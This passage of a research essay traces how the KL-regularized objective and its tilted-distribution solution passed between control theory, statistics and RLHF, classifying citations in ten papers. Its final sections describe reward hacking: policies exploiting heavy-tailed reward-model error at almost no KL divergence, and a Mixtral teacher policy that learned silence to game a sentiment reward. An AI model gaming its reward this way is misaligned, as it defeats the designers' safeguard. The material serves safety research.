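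The evidence is too weak to show that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples shows that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. The words "in principle" also make the claim impossible to refute. When a discovery has only one known author, someone else may have stopped working on it after hearing the news, or someone not yet born may have been going to make it later.

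### Whether they found the same thing

In a 1959 essay, Thomas Kuhn questioned the lists' assumption that simultaneous discoverers found the same thing. He examined a standard example, energy conservation, which twelve Europeans had grasped in whole or in part in the decades around 1840. Julius Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz stated a general principle between 1842 and 1847 and backed it with numbers. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin and two others held only that heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate. Michael Faraday, William Grove and two others wrote of a single force that takes many forms and never disappears. Kuhn argued that these men had not said the same thing at the time. Their statements look alike to readers who know the finished theory and can pick out the parts that fit it.

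This objection is weaker for equations, because algebra can establish whether two formulas are equal. But it still applies to what the researchers thought they were doing. Kappen's 2005 paper, for example, does not present its control cost as a KL divergence. Calling it a discovery of KL-regularized control reads a later result back into it, even though that reading is mathematically valid.

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in 1983, when he asked whether Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. He counted a discovery only if it was the central message of the work that contained it, meaning that the author announced it, developed it and kept returning to it. Patinkin took Keynes's central message to be that changes in total output bring saving and investment into balance. He concluded that the others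 had not anticipated Keynes, because they had come close to saying this while arguing for something else.

Patinkin's test works well for assigning credit, because someone who mentions an idea once and drops it has probably not seen its importance. Applied to the tilted distribution, it would exclude Cramér, who used tilting as a step toward estimating small probabilities, and every paper in which the formula is an intermediate line. But these are still derivations, and they are the best evidence of how easily researchers reach the formula.

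### How much chance explains

Suppose that many researchers are at work, that each has a small chance of making any particular discovery, and that none of them influences another. The number of people who make a given discovery then follows a Poisson distribution,

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!,

where μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, counting the discoveries that nobody makes. At μ = 1, the probability of no discoverer is e^(−1), or 0.368. The probability of exactly one is also 0.368. For two discoverers, divide by 2 to get 0.184, and for three, divide that by 3 to get 0.061.

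Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared these numbers with Merton's cases in 1963. He imagined 1,000 possible discoveries.

| Number of discoverers | Expected by chance | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this into a rival to Merton's account. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, includes a 1978 study reporting that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's counts and those of Ogburn and Thomas. It also includes a 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, which compared three explanations: chance, individual genius and the *zeitgeist*, the view that discoveries come when the time is ripe. Chance did best, followed by the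 zeitgeist.

If chance is the explanation, discoveries are far from inevitable. In the table, 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries are never made. Simonton calls these "nulltons". Of the 632 that are made, only 264, or 42%, have more than one discoverer.

But those first two rows are extrapolated from the others, because the data begin at two discoverers. The claim about inevitability depends on how many discoveries had one or none. In simulations from 1986, Simonton varied the mechanism, for example by letting news of successes and failures spread or by making some discoveries easier than others. The versions produced matching distributions of multiples but different numbers of nulltons, so a good fit to the lists does not show which process produced them.

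The last row of the table fits badly, since chance predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers and Merton had eight. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had proposed that each published success discourages further attempts, which would make large multiples rarer than the simple model predicts. Simonton found that any such effect in the data was small and in the opposite direction, with one success associated with slightly more of the others. The same pattern would appear if a few discoveries were much easier than the rest, or if many more people needed them, because those few would have many more discoverers than an average of one would suggest. A short formula that answers a common question belongs in this group.

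### How often researchers are anticipated

Modern studies avoid the problem of famous cases by starting from a whole population of projects, papers or patents. Clancy reviews five of these studies, including *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter and colleagues, 2020), which examines new technical terms.

| Study | Sample | Sign of independent discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
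| Hagstrom, 1974 | 1,947 academics surveyed in 1966 | Someone else published first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein, 2020 | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams working on the same protein | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues, 2020 | 3,488 new terms, 2007–2011 | Two papers introducing a term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| Bikard, 2020 | 29.3 million biomedical papers | Later papers citing two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs, under 0.1% of papers |
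| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020 | About 6.3 million US patents | A legal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% of patents |

Warren Hagstrom inferred the risk of being anticipated on a project from a survey of mathematicians and natural scientists. In the survey, 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project is about twice that. Over their careers, 63% of respondents had been anticipated at least once, and 16% more than once. The project and career figures agree reasonably well, since a scientist who completes 40 projects at a risk of 2.5% each has a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once.

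Hill and Stein's study comes closest to a complete count. Structural biologists normally deposit their model of a protein in a shared databank before publication, and the databank keeps it confidential until then, so even a team that loses the race to publish leaves a dated record. The other rates are harder to interpret. Painter and colleagues' 5.6% includes cases where the same authors used a new term in two papers, and Clancy suggests that 2–3% is more realistic. Michaël Bikard's method finds only pairs in which both papers have at least five citations, so it misses most cases.

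These rates are hard to reconcile with an average of one discoverer per discovery. Under the Poisson model, a rate of 2.9% implies a μ of about 0.06, while the ratio of triple to double discoveries in Merton's list, 51 to 179, implies a μ of 0.85. Part of the gap arises because people stop working on a problem once they hear of a solution. Much of the rest probably arises because the lists overrepresent important discoveries and those with many claimants. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that everyone expects to be big, and uncommon otherwise.

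Hill and Stein also found that teams that came second were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and that they received about 20% fewer citations. In this field at least, the second team still gets most of the credit, although Merton wrote that few scientists react calmly when someone else makes their discovery first.

A second person may take decades to discover a typical idea. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so in the next 20 years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which may be wrong, but periods when scientists were cut off from each other give some support to the view that rediscovery is slow. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, the share of citations to the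 other side's papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. During the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, although Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

Separate research communities tend to learn different things. When several of them find the same formula, either it is unusually easy to find or the communities were less separate than they seem.

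### What to expect of a five-line proof

Deciding to optimize the KL-regularized objective is the difficult step. Its exact solution is unusually easy to find for anyone who has written down the objective and knows that KL divergence is never negative. Merton set aside fairly routine problems like this, which are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously, as the "small change" of science.

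An experiment with students suggests how much a well-posed problem helps. Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* cites a study in which a third of the participants found the law when given the original data without labels. Suppose that 15 research groups write down the KL-regularized objective and that each has a one-in-three chance of solving it. On average, five would succeed, and the chance that fewer than two would is 2%. Simonton's model and Merton's both predict many independent discoveries here, without assuming genius or an exceptional moment in history.

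Patinkin's criterion suggests that little credit will follow. A team beaten to a protein structure loses the main result of its paper, but a team that finds its lemma in an older paper loses only one line, so it has little reason to search for the older paper before publishing or to argue about priority afterward. The names of formulas are also a poor guide to their origins. Exponential tilting, the Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker–Varadhan formula would lead a reader to three different literatures. *On the History of Hellin’s Law* recalls the statistician Stephen Stigler's 1980 rule that "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". Stigler credited the rule to Merton, and another author had already stated it in 1976.

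If Kuhn is right, we should expect people to notice the equivalence late. A control engineer who minimizes control cost and a linguist who wants half of all biographies to be about women don't appear to be working on the same problem. The resemblance becomes visible when somebody writes both problems in the same notation, which usually takes someone who has read both literatures.

All three predictions match the record so far, but this is weak evidence that the discoveries were independent. A formula that everyone had learned from the same textbook would also appear in many papers, attract little credit and often go uncited. Counting appearances cannot distinguish the two cases, so we need to find out what each group knew and when.

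### Four kinds of arrival

Existing terms for repeated discovery are too loose to classify these cases. In *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) defines multiples as independent and often simultaneous, and parallel discoveries as independent and simultaneous, but then uses the two terms interchangeably. Four categories separate the cases better.

| Category | What the researchers knew | Evidence for it | Independent? |
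|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | They took the result from earlier work | A citation where they use it, or a shared author | No |
| Knowingly rederived | They knew the result and proved it again | A citation next to a new proof | Only the proof |
| Unknowingly rederived | The result was public, but they had not met it | A later acknowledgment, and no earlier link between the groups | Yes |
| Simultaneous | Neither result was public when the other group did its work | Dated drafts or close release dates | Yes |

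The categories apply to individual results, not whole papers, because one paper can inherit its objective, rederive the solution and be the first to publish a training loss based on it. Two papers that never cite each other may both have taken the formula from a third. In that case, neither adds to the number of independent discoveries, because the Poisson model counts only discoveries that were not learned from someone else.

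People can unknowingly rederive an earlier result even when it is easy to look up. Around 2000, the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patents. According to Clancy, this reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5–15%. Some of the remaining overlap may come from inventors who knew the earlier idea and failed to make theirs different enough, but other inventors may not have found it.

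Citations are imperfect evidence of whether a discovery was independent. Authors sometimes add a reference after finishing the work because a reviewer or colleague pointed it out, so a reference alone doesn't show that they borrowed anything. A missing reference doesn't prove that they had never seen the earlier work, and neither does a sincere denial. Merton quotes Freud's admission that a careful look at apparently original ideas, including his own, tends to uncover sources that their author had read and forgotten.

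Dates are more reliable, but they can rule out borrowing only when the two releases are close together. If a paper came out years after the earlier result and doesn't give a source for the formula, the formula may be borrowed or unknowingly rederived, and for one this short the correct entry is "unknown".

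## The citation trail

Reference lists can fill in some of the unknown entries. The useful evidence is which sources authors credit when they use a result. The objective and its solution need separate checks because a paper can take them from different fields.

The sample is ten papers from 2017 to 2024, each of which introduced a method or proof that earlier sections describe. They cover control as inference, controlled text generation, preference learning and flow networks. The sample is small and not random, and Marc Dymetman co-wrote three of the papers, so they are not ten separate cases. The sample also begins after the control papers of 1996 to 2006, so it cannot show whether Kárný, Kappen and Todorov arrived at their KL costs independently of one another.

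### Where the penalty came from

Jaques and colleagues took Sequence Tutor's objective from Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. They also cite Robert Stengel's 1986 textbook for the wider field of stochastic optimal control, and Ziebart's maximum entropy method for inferring rewards as a special case. They claim to contribute the connection to sequence generation and a comparison of three learning algorithms.

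Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to two papers by Jaques. None of the other 46 entries in their reference list is about KL control or control as inference. The oldest entry is a 2008 paper on choosing which examples to label, and the rest date from 2014 or later. The list omits the first papers by Kappen and Todorov, which both predate 2008.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) credits the objective to Sequence Tutor and to a 2020 paper on dialogue by Jaques and others, and takes its description of the RLHF pipeline from Ziegler. It does not cite Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik or Ziebart.

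Control theory therefore dropped out of the references after one step. A reader of the DPO paper can still reach Todorov in two citations, through Sequence Tutor, Korbak and colleagues' 2022 paper or Levine's tutorial. Ziegler's paper links to KL control only through Jaques.

The DPO paper cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for its model of human choices, a 1975 paper by Robin Plackett for the extension to rankings, and Ronald Williams's 1992 paper for REINFORCE, so a general neglect of old work cannot explain the omission. Yet its oldest source for the penalty is only six years older than the DPO paper itself. One likely reason is that the preference model is named after its inventors, whereas Rafailov and colleagues learned of the penalty as one step in a training recipe.

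### Who gets credit for the solution

Ziegler and colleagues needed the optimal policy to check how well their training worked, and they wrote it down without a proof or a source. They could have adapted it from Sequence Tutor, which gives the policy for one of its algorithms as

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp(G(s,a)),

where G is the learned value of the next note or token. If a single action produces the whole text, G is r/β and this is the tilted distribution. They could equally have derived it in a few lines or known it already. Nothing in the paper distinguishes these possibilities, so the entry stays "unknown".

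In 2020 Khalifa and colleagues credited the formula to Ziegler, and in 2022 Korbak and colleagues noted that its source was missing and supplied their own proof.

The central step of that proof was already public. In the 2018 tutorial, Levine fits a policy by minimizing its reverse KL to the posterior over trajectories, and shows that with deterministic dynamics this maximizes expected reward plus entropy. Korbak and colleagues cite the tutorial and acknowledge that control as distribution matching "has resurfaced numerous times" in reinforcement learning. They also cite Todorov for the penalty, and his 2006 paper gives the solution of each step as a tilted distribution. However, they trace the formula to Ziegler and prove it again, so the presence of Todorov in their reference list would wrongly suggest that they took the solution from him.

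Rafailov and colleagues credit the solution to Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression, a 2019 paper by Xue Bin Peng and others on a related method called advantage-weighted regression, and the papers by Korbak and by Go. They do not credit Ziegler for it, although Ziegler's paper gives the same formula for the same use. They call the derivation "straightforward" and give it in full in an appendix, with Gibbs' inequality as the last step.

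The paper's statement of author contributions suggests why the two regression papers come first. Archit Sharma began the group's discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote an early analysis connecting it to DPO. Rafael Rafailov had proposed token-level reward models, and derived the DPO objective. The citations seem to reflect how the group arrived at the formula, which need not be where it originated.

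The oldest of the four credits, Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression, is also an imperfect match. Levine describes it as related to control as inference but distinct from it, because fitting a policy to weighted samples minimizes the forward KL. Its exponential weights are those of the tilted distribution, but the method solves a different problem from the one in RLHF.

### A second source, in statistics

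Khalifa and colleagues took GDC's solution from outside reinforcement learning. In their appendix, they identify the main theorem as a restatement of two results from Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields's 2004 tutorial on information theory and statistics. They credit Jaynes's 1957 paper for the special case with a uniform reference. This attribution includes page numbers and is the most exact in the sample.

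The GDC paper still does not count as independent of RLHF. Its introduction discusses the penalties used by Jaques and Ziegler as earlier attempts to stop a model from degenerating during training, and its experiments use Ziegler's method as a baseline. The researchers knew about the problem from the RLHF literature, although they took their solution from a different one.

They did miss one precedent, the 2001 sentence models of Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu, and acknowledged it in a late footnote. This is the clearest case of unknowing rederivation in the sample, although they rederived the use of exponential models to control whole texts, not the KL-regularized objective.

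More people seem to have missed another precedent, reward augmented maximum likelihood, which Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It trains a translation model on the correct translation and on variants a few edits away from it. Jaques and colleagues discuss the method and report its inventors' finding that it minimizes a KL divergence involving a distribution proportional to the exponentiated reward. This is a tilted distribution with a uniform reference, applied to text three years before Ziegler's paper. Ziegler, Khalifa and Rafailov do not cite Norouzi's paper. Norouzi later co-wrote the Trust-PCL paper, whose loss reappeared in flow networks.

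### Ten papers classified

Levine's tutorial is a special case because its purpose is to collect earlier work. Levine says the link between control and inference is "not a new one" and traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's hidden state from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The tutorial then covers Hagai Attias's 2003 method for planning by inference, followed by the work of Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart. Levine treats these approaches as one framework and rederives the solution in a common notation.

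The other four papers are easier to place. The table below lists the sources that earlier sections named for Trust-PCL and Inverse Preference Learning. Three of the six people who wrote Go's paper had co-written Korbak's. Venkatraman and colleagues started from Bayes' rule, so the tilted distribution defined their task and they had no optimum to derive.

In the table, "inherited" means the authors took the result from earlier work, and "rederived" means they knew the result and derived it again.

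| Paper | Source of the objective | Class | Source of the solution | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik | Inherited | Rawlik, Fox, with new derivations | Rederived |
| Nachum and colleagues, 2017 | Methods that limit each update | Inherited | Peters, Rawlik, Kappen's group | Inherited |
| Levine, 2018 | Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint, Ziebart | Inherited | The same works, with a new derivation | Rederived |
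| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Jaques | Inherited | None given | Unknown |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2020 | Jaynes, Csiszár and Shields | Inherited | Csiszár and Shields | Inherited |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2022 | Todorov, Kappen, Jaques, Ziegler | Inherited | Ziegler, with a new proof | Rederived |
| Go and colleagues, 2023 | Korbak, through shared authors | Inherited | Korbak, through shared authors | Inherited |
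| Hejna and Sadigh, 2023 | Hejna's paper with Ermon | Inherited | Hejna's paper with Ermon | Inherited |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Jaques | Inherited | Peters and Schaal, Peng, Korbak, Go, with a new proof | Rederived |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, 2024 | Trajectory balance | Inherited | Bayes' rule | Inherited |

"Fox" in the first row is Roy Fox, whose group introduced G-learning in 2015.

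All ten papers took their objective from earlier work, though not all from the same source. Five also took the solution from earlier work. In four others, the researchers derived the solution again, knowing that it already existed, and the remaining paper doesn't indicate where its solution came from. No researchers in the sample arrived at the KL-regularized objective without having seen it or a closely related one.

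Ten papers are too few to establish that such cases are rare. Even with a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 26%. The selection also favors well-connected papers, because a history of this literature is unlikely to include a paper that nobody linked to it.

Independence is more plausible for narrower results. Inverse Preference Learning and DPO came out within days of each other, but both groups worked at Stanford and shared a collaborator, Stefano Ermon. Release dates can rule out copying from a published paper, but not informal discussion between the groups.

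The loss in Relative Trajectory Balance is probably an independent rederivation of the loss in Trust-PCL, which the paper does not cite. This is uncertain because Deleu's thesis shows that someone in the same research community knew of a closely related connection within months.

### The word "independent" in both directions

RLHF's objective was therefore not an independent rediscovery of KL control. The KL penalty passed from Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik to Jaques, then to Ziegler, and then into standard practice, with a citation at every step. Later researchers who don't mention control theory are still using a penalty that came from it.

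RLHF took the KL penalty from control, but not the whole theory. Todorov's main result, the linear Bellman equation, did not carry over. Neither did the proof of the optimum, which Korbak and Rafailov each wrote out again. GDC's solution came through information geometry, a different branch of mathematics with its own textbooks. The two fields may still have a common source, because Ziebart's maximum entropy methods also go back to Jaynes.

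Researchers mostly picked up the idea as a loss function they could add to a training program, and doing that requires citing only the most recent paper that used it. In 2019, the theory behind it would have been useful only to someone who wanted to know the exact optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues covered with one formula in one experiment.

### How typical the pattern is

Large citation studies suggest that these reference lists are fairly ordinary. In *We Are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), 3.1 million citations from them and 1.8 million to them. Most of the outgoing citations went to computer science, with less than 8% going to linguistics and less than 3% each to mathematics and psychology. The researchers' index of how widely a field spreads its citations, which is zero if they all go to a single field,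 fell for NLP from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record.

NLP researchers also cite mostly recent work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the citations in about 71,500 papers and found that 62% of cited works were at most five years old and 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited papers rose until 2014 and then began to fall.

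Of the 51 entries in the DPO paper's reference list, 34 (67%) were at most five years old and seven (14%) were more than ten years old, which is close to the average for the field. Ziegler's list is far more recent than average, with 98% of its entries at most five years old.

These averages also show that a missing reference proves little. Suppose an NLP paper has 50 references, 17% of them are more than ten years old, and 3% of those older references are to a discipline such as mathematics. That makes 0.26 references to older mathematics per paper, or about one for every four papers. This figure is rough, because researchers who cite mathematics may prefer its classics. Even so, most papers would lack a reference to a control article from 2006 whether or not their authors had read it. The comparison is also weaker because several papers in the sample appeared at machine learning conferences,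 where citation habits may differ.

In a third study, *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve machine learning and NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

Researchers on both sides of that division use the KL-regularized objective. Ziegler and colleagues present their work as a step toward safety methods such as debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge. Khalifa and colleagues wanted to reduce social bias, and they cite the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the harms of large language models. The two papers' reference lists have little in common, but Khalifa cites Ziegler, and Rafailov cites two of GDC's successors, though not GDC itself. A few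 papers again provide most of the connections, since Ziegler and Khalifa are both linked to control theory through the work of Jaques. However, Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, and people can read each other's papers without writing one together.

### What citations cannot show

Some influence does not appear in citations. Jaques and colleagues thanked Greg Wayne, Sergey Levine and Timothy Lillicrap for discussions of reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control, a year before Levine's tutorial appeared. Ideas can also spread through co-authors. Christopher Buckley co-wrote a 2017 review of the free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience that treats perception and action as approximate inference, before writing with Korbak and Perez on the Bayesian reading of RLHF. His work on both papers is a reason to suspect a connection but does not establish one.

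Merton described a more basic problem, which he called obliteration by incorporation. Once everyone in a field knows an idea, authors stop citing its source, so the most influential work can be cited the least. In this sample, Ziegler, Khalifa and Rafailov all build their methods on KL divergence, but none of them cites the 1951 paper in which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it. Rafailov and colleagues also invoke Gibbs' inequality by name without citing Gibbs. These missing citations don't suggest that they discovered either idea independently.

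The missing source for Ziegler's formula could have the same explanation. The tilted distribution may have seemed too familiar to need a reference to someone trained in statistical physics or maximum entropy reinforcement learning. But if the readers of RLHF papers had shared that background, Korbak and colleagues would have had little reason to prove the formula in 2022, and Rafailov and colleagues would have had little reason to devote a page of their appendix to it in 2023. The result was apparently well known in one community but new to the next, so the missing citation is especially hard to interpret. An early draft or the authors' recollection might settle the matter, though they would be trying to remember where they got a single line in 2019.

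## What the separation cost alignment research

The separation between these literatures did harm only if one field already had a result that researchers in another later needed, and knowing it would plausibly have changed what they did or concluded. The second condition is harder to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from cases where someone eventually connected two fields and measured the effect.

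Repeated proofs of the exact solution do not meet that last condition. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the tilted distribution again with a Lagrange multiplier, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) credits the optimal policy to a 2023 paper by Zhang. An older citation would not have changed either paper's result.

### What one borrowed technique was worth

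In 2022, Korbak and colleagues measured the gain from using a reinforcement learning technique, the baseline, in GDC. GDC weights each sampled text by P(y)/π(y), where P is the unnormalized target and π is the policy. These weights make training noisy. Reinforcement learning had long reduced such noise by subtracting a baseline, usually the policy's average reward, from every reward. In GDC the average weight is always Z, the normalizing constant of P, so Z is the natural baseline, and samples from the whole training run can help estimate it.

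In the three-reply example, if the policy already matches the target at β = 1, every reply has the weight 2.793. Without a baseline, each update still raises the probability of the sampled reply, and these changes cancel only on average. Subtracting Z = 2.793 makes every update zero. For the untrained model, the same subtraction changes the weights from 1, 2.718 and 7.389 to −1.793, −0.075 and 4.596, so sampling a brush-off now lowers its probability.

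The experiments used the smallest GPT-2 on ten tasks. Six required every text to have some feature, such as a particular word or a positive tone, two set the proportion of texts that should have a feature, and two combined both kinds of requirement. With the baseline, the models met the constraints slightly better and stayed closer to both the target and the original model. The researchers then repeated two tasks with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts, and the baseline helped most with small batches. On the task of including the word "amazing", GDC with the baseline and batches of 256 needed a million samples before half its texts contained the word. Plain GDC with the same batch size never reached half. Larger batches also reduce noise, but they require more samples. With batches of 2,048, the version with the baseline needed four million.

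This case meets all three conditions. Baselines date back to at least 1990, the training rule behind GDC dates to 2019, and the improvement, adding a baseline to that rule, came in 2022. The GDC experiments already included REINFORCE, an algorithm that normally uses a baseline, as a comparison, so unread papers were not the problem. The missing step was recognizing that a method that doesn't maximize reward could also use a baseline. The delay meant two or three years of noisier training, on small models.

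The separation led to a wrong conclusion about KL-regularized reinforcement learning in the 2024 flow-network comparison. The conclusion stood for sixteen months, until Deleu and colleagues traced it to a wrongly specified reward. Writing down the tilted distribution for that reward would have revealed the mistake, and several papers on language models already contained the formula. This case also meets all three conditions, although the error affected a comparison between methods and not the new method itself.

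### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

More is at stake when the KL penalty serves as a safeguard. Ziegler and colleagues used it partly to keep the policy near texts on which the reward model is accurate. That works only if a small divergence prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that it sometimes does not in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

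Write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is what the designers want and X is the error. Let T(t) be the probability, under the reference, that the reward exceeds t. The reward is heavy-tailed if T(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(at) T(t) grows without limit for every positive a. Now choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of the outputs above it from T(t) to c/t, without changing the proportions among those outputs or among the rest. Each of them earns more than t, so expected reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence from the reference is less than

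(c/t) log [ 1/T(t) ].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm is eventually smaller than a·t for any a > 0. The divergence is then below c·a, so it approaches zero as t grows, while the gain in reward does not shrink. This holds for any c.

The table applies this construction with c = 10 to two reward distributions that both start with a mean of 1.5. The heavy-tailed one has T(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and the light-tailed one is exponential.

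| Threshold t | New probability above t | Heavy tail: reward | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: reward | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.056 | 11.5 | 6.342 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 11.5 | 6.659 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 11.5 | 6.667 |

If V is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero divergence from the reference model has nearly the same average V. The reward's heavy tail must then come from the error, and the policy in the last row earns eleven times the original reward with almost no improvement in V.

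Independent, light-tailed errors do not cause this harm. Since exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), tilting acts on V and X separately. V ends up with the same distribution as if the reward had been perfect, as long as Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case V can grow without limit as β falls. Light tails are not enough without independence. They describe a reward whose errors are large only when V is mediocre, between −1 and 1. The highest rewards then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large errors, and selecting for them brings the average of V back to zero, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each value of V.

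Measurements of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggest light tails. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The experiments also included a search for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in reward. A better search might find sequences with more extreme rewards. Rewards are bounded when a model's text length is limited, so a heavy tail is a matter of degree.

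### The same problem in finance

Financial risk analysts had already studied the equations for maximizing expected reward under a KL limit, with losses in place of rewards. They start from an estimated distribution of losses, consider every distribution within a set KL divergence of it, and find the highest expected loss.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, solved a general version of the problem and extended it to what they call pathological cases, where the worst case is not guaranteed to have an exponential form. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, stated that around a heavy-tailed model, even the smallest set of this kind contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst expected loss is infinite. They name three earlier papers that had hinted at this problem.

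The result also follows from the formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the KL-regularized objective has no upper limit. For any β, some policy therefore has an arbitrarily large gain after subtracting the penalty. That policy can be mixed with the reference until the divergence is at most ε. Mixing reduces the divergence at least as fast as the gain, so the mixture still gains at least βε, which has no limit because β can be arbitrarily large. This is why the exact solution requires Z to be finite. The proofs by Korbak and colleagues and in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* omit this condition, which is harmless for bounded rewards.

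Kwa and colleagues cite a textbook on heavy-tailed distributions but no work on financial model risk. The central result had been available there for nine years, and RLHF researchers had needed it since at least 2019. Knowing this literature could also have changed the paper's conclusions, because it left open whether another penalty would work, a question Kruse and colleagues had partly answered. In the Kruse analysis, KL suits light-tailed models, while polynomial divergences, such as the chi-squared divergence, suit power-law tails. Neither suits the lognormal distributions in between, so Kruse and colleagues designed a new family of divergences. I consider this a real loss for theory, but evidence of practical harm is weak because the reward models tested seem to have light tails.

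The risk literature has continued to develop separately. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) studies how the choice of distance affects the worst-case tail. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that shrinking the set of models does not avoid the problem, because every such set around a model with a power-law tail contains models with heavier tails.

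### When the reference is only an imitation

A KL penalty also depends on the reference being trustworthy. A designer may trust the people a pretrained model imitates without trusting every guess the model makes about them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to the model and still be far from the people. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.01. KL(person, model), the divergence that imitation training tries to reduce, is only about 0.01. But if a policy copies the model exactly, KL(policy, person) is infinite.

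Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over all computable models of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Every such model has a variant that behaves identently until some unprecedented event, then pursues reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variants keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, because they fit all data from before the event as well as the originals do. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore has a divergence of at most Δ log 2 from the imitator, or about 13.9 nats for 20 bits. More data about the person makes simple unprecedented events rarer, though extremely slowly, and does not lower the weight of the variants.

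No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behavior in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a trained policy played the teacher, earning reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The policy had a strict divergence limit of 10 or 20 for a whole 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student often responded with an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence, and continuing it added little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons at a limit of 10 and 89% at a limit of 20.

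A divergence of 10 corresponds to a pattern that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent, so a low divergence per token doesn't prevent it. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator to a simple behavior with only a small KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether maximizing reward is itself a simple behavior.

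Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If the true model is among those models, this probability is never higher than the person's, so the divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the person. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently for a language model.

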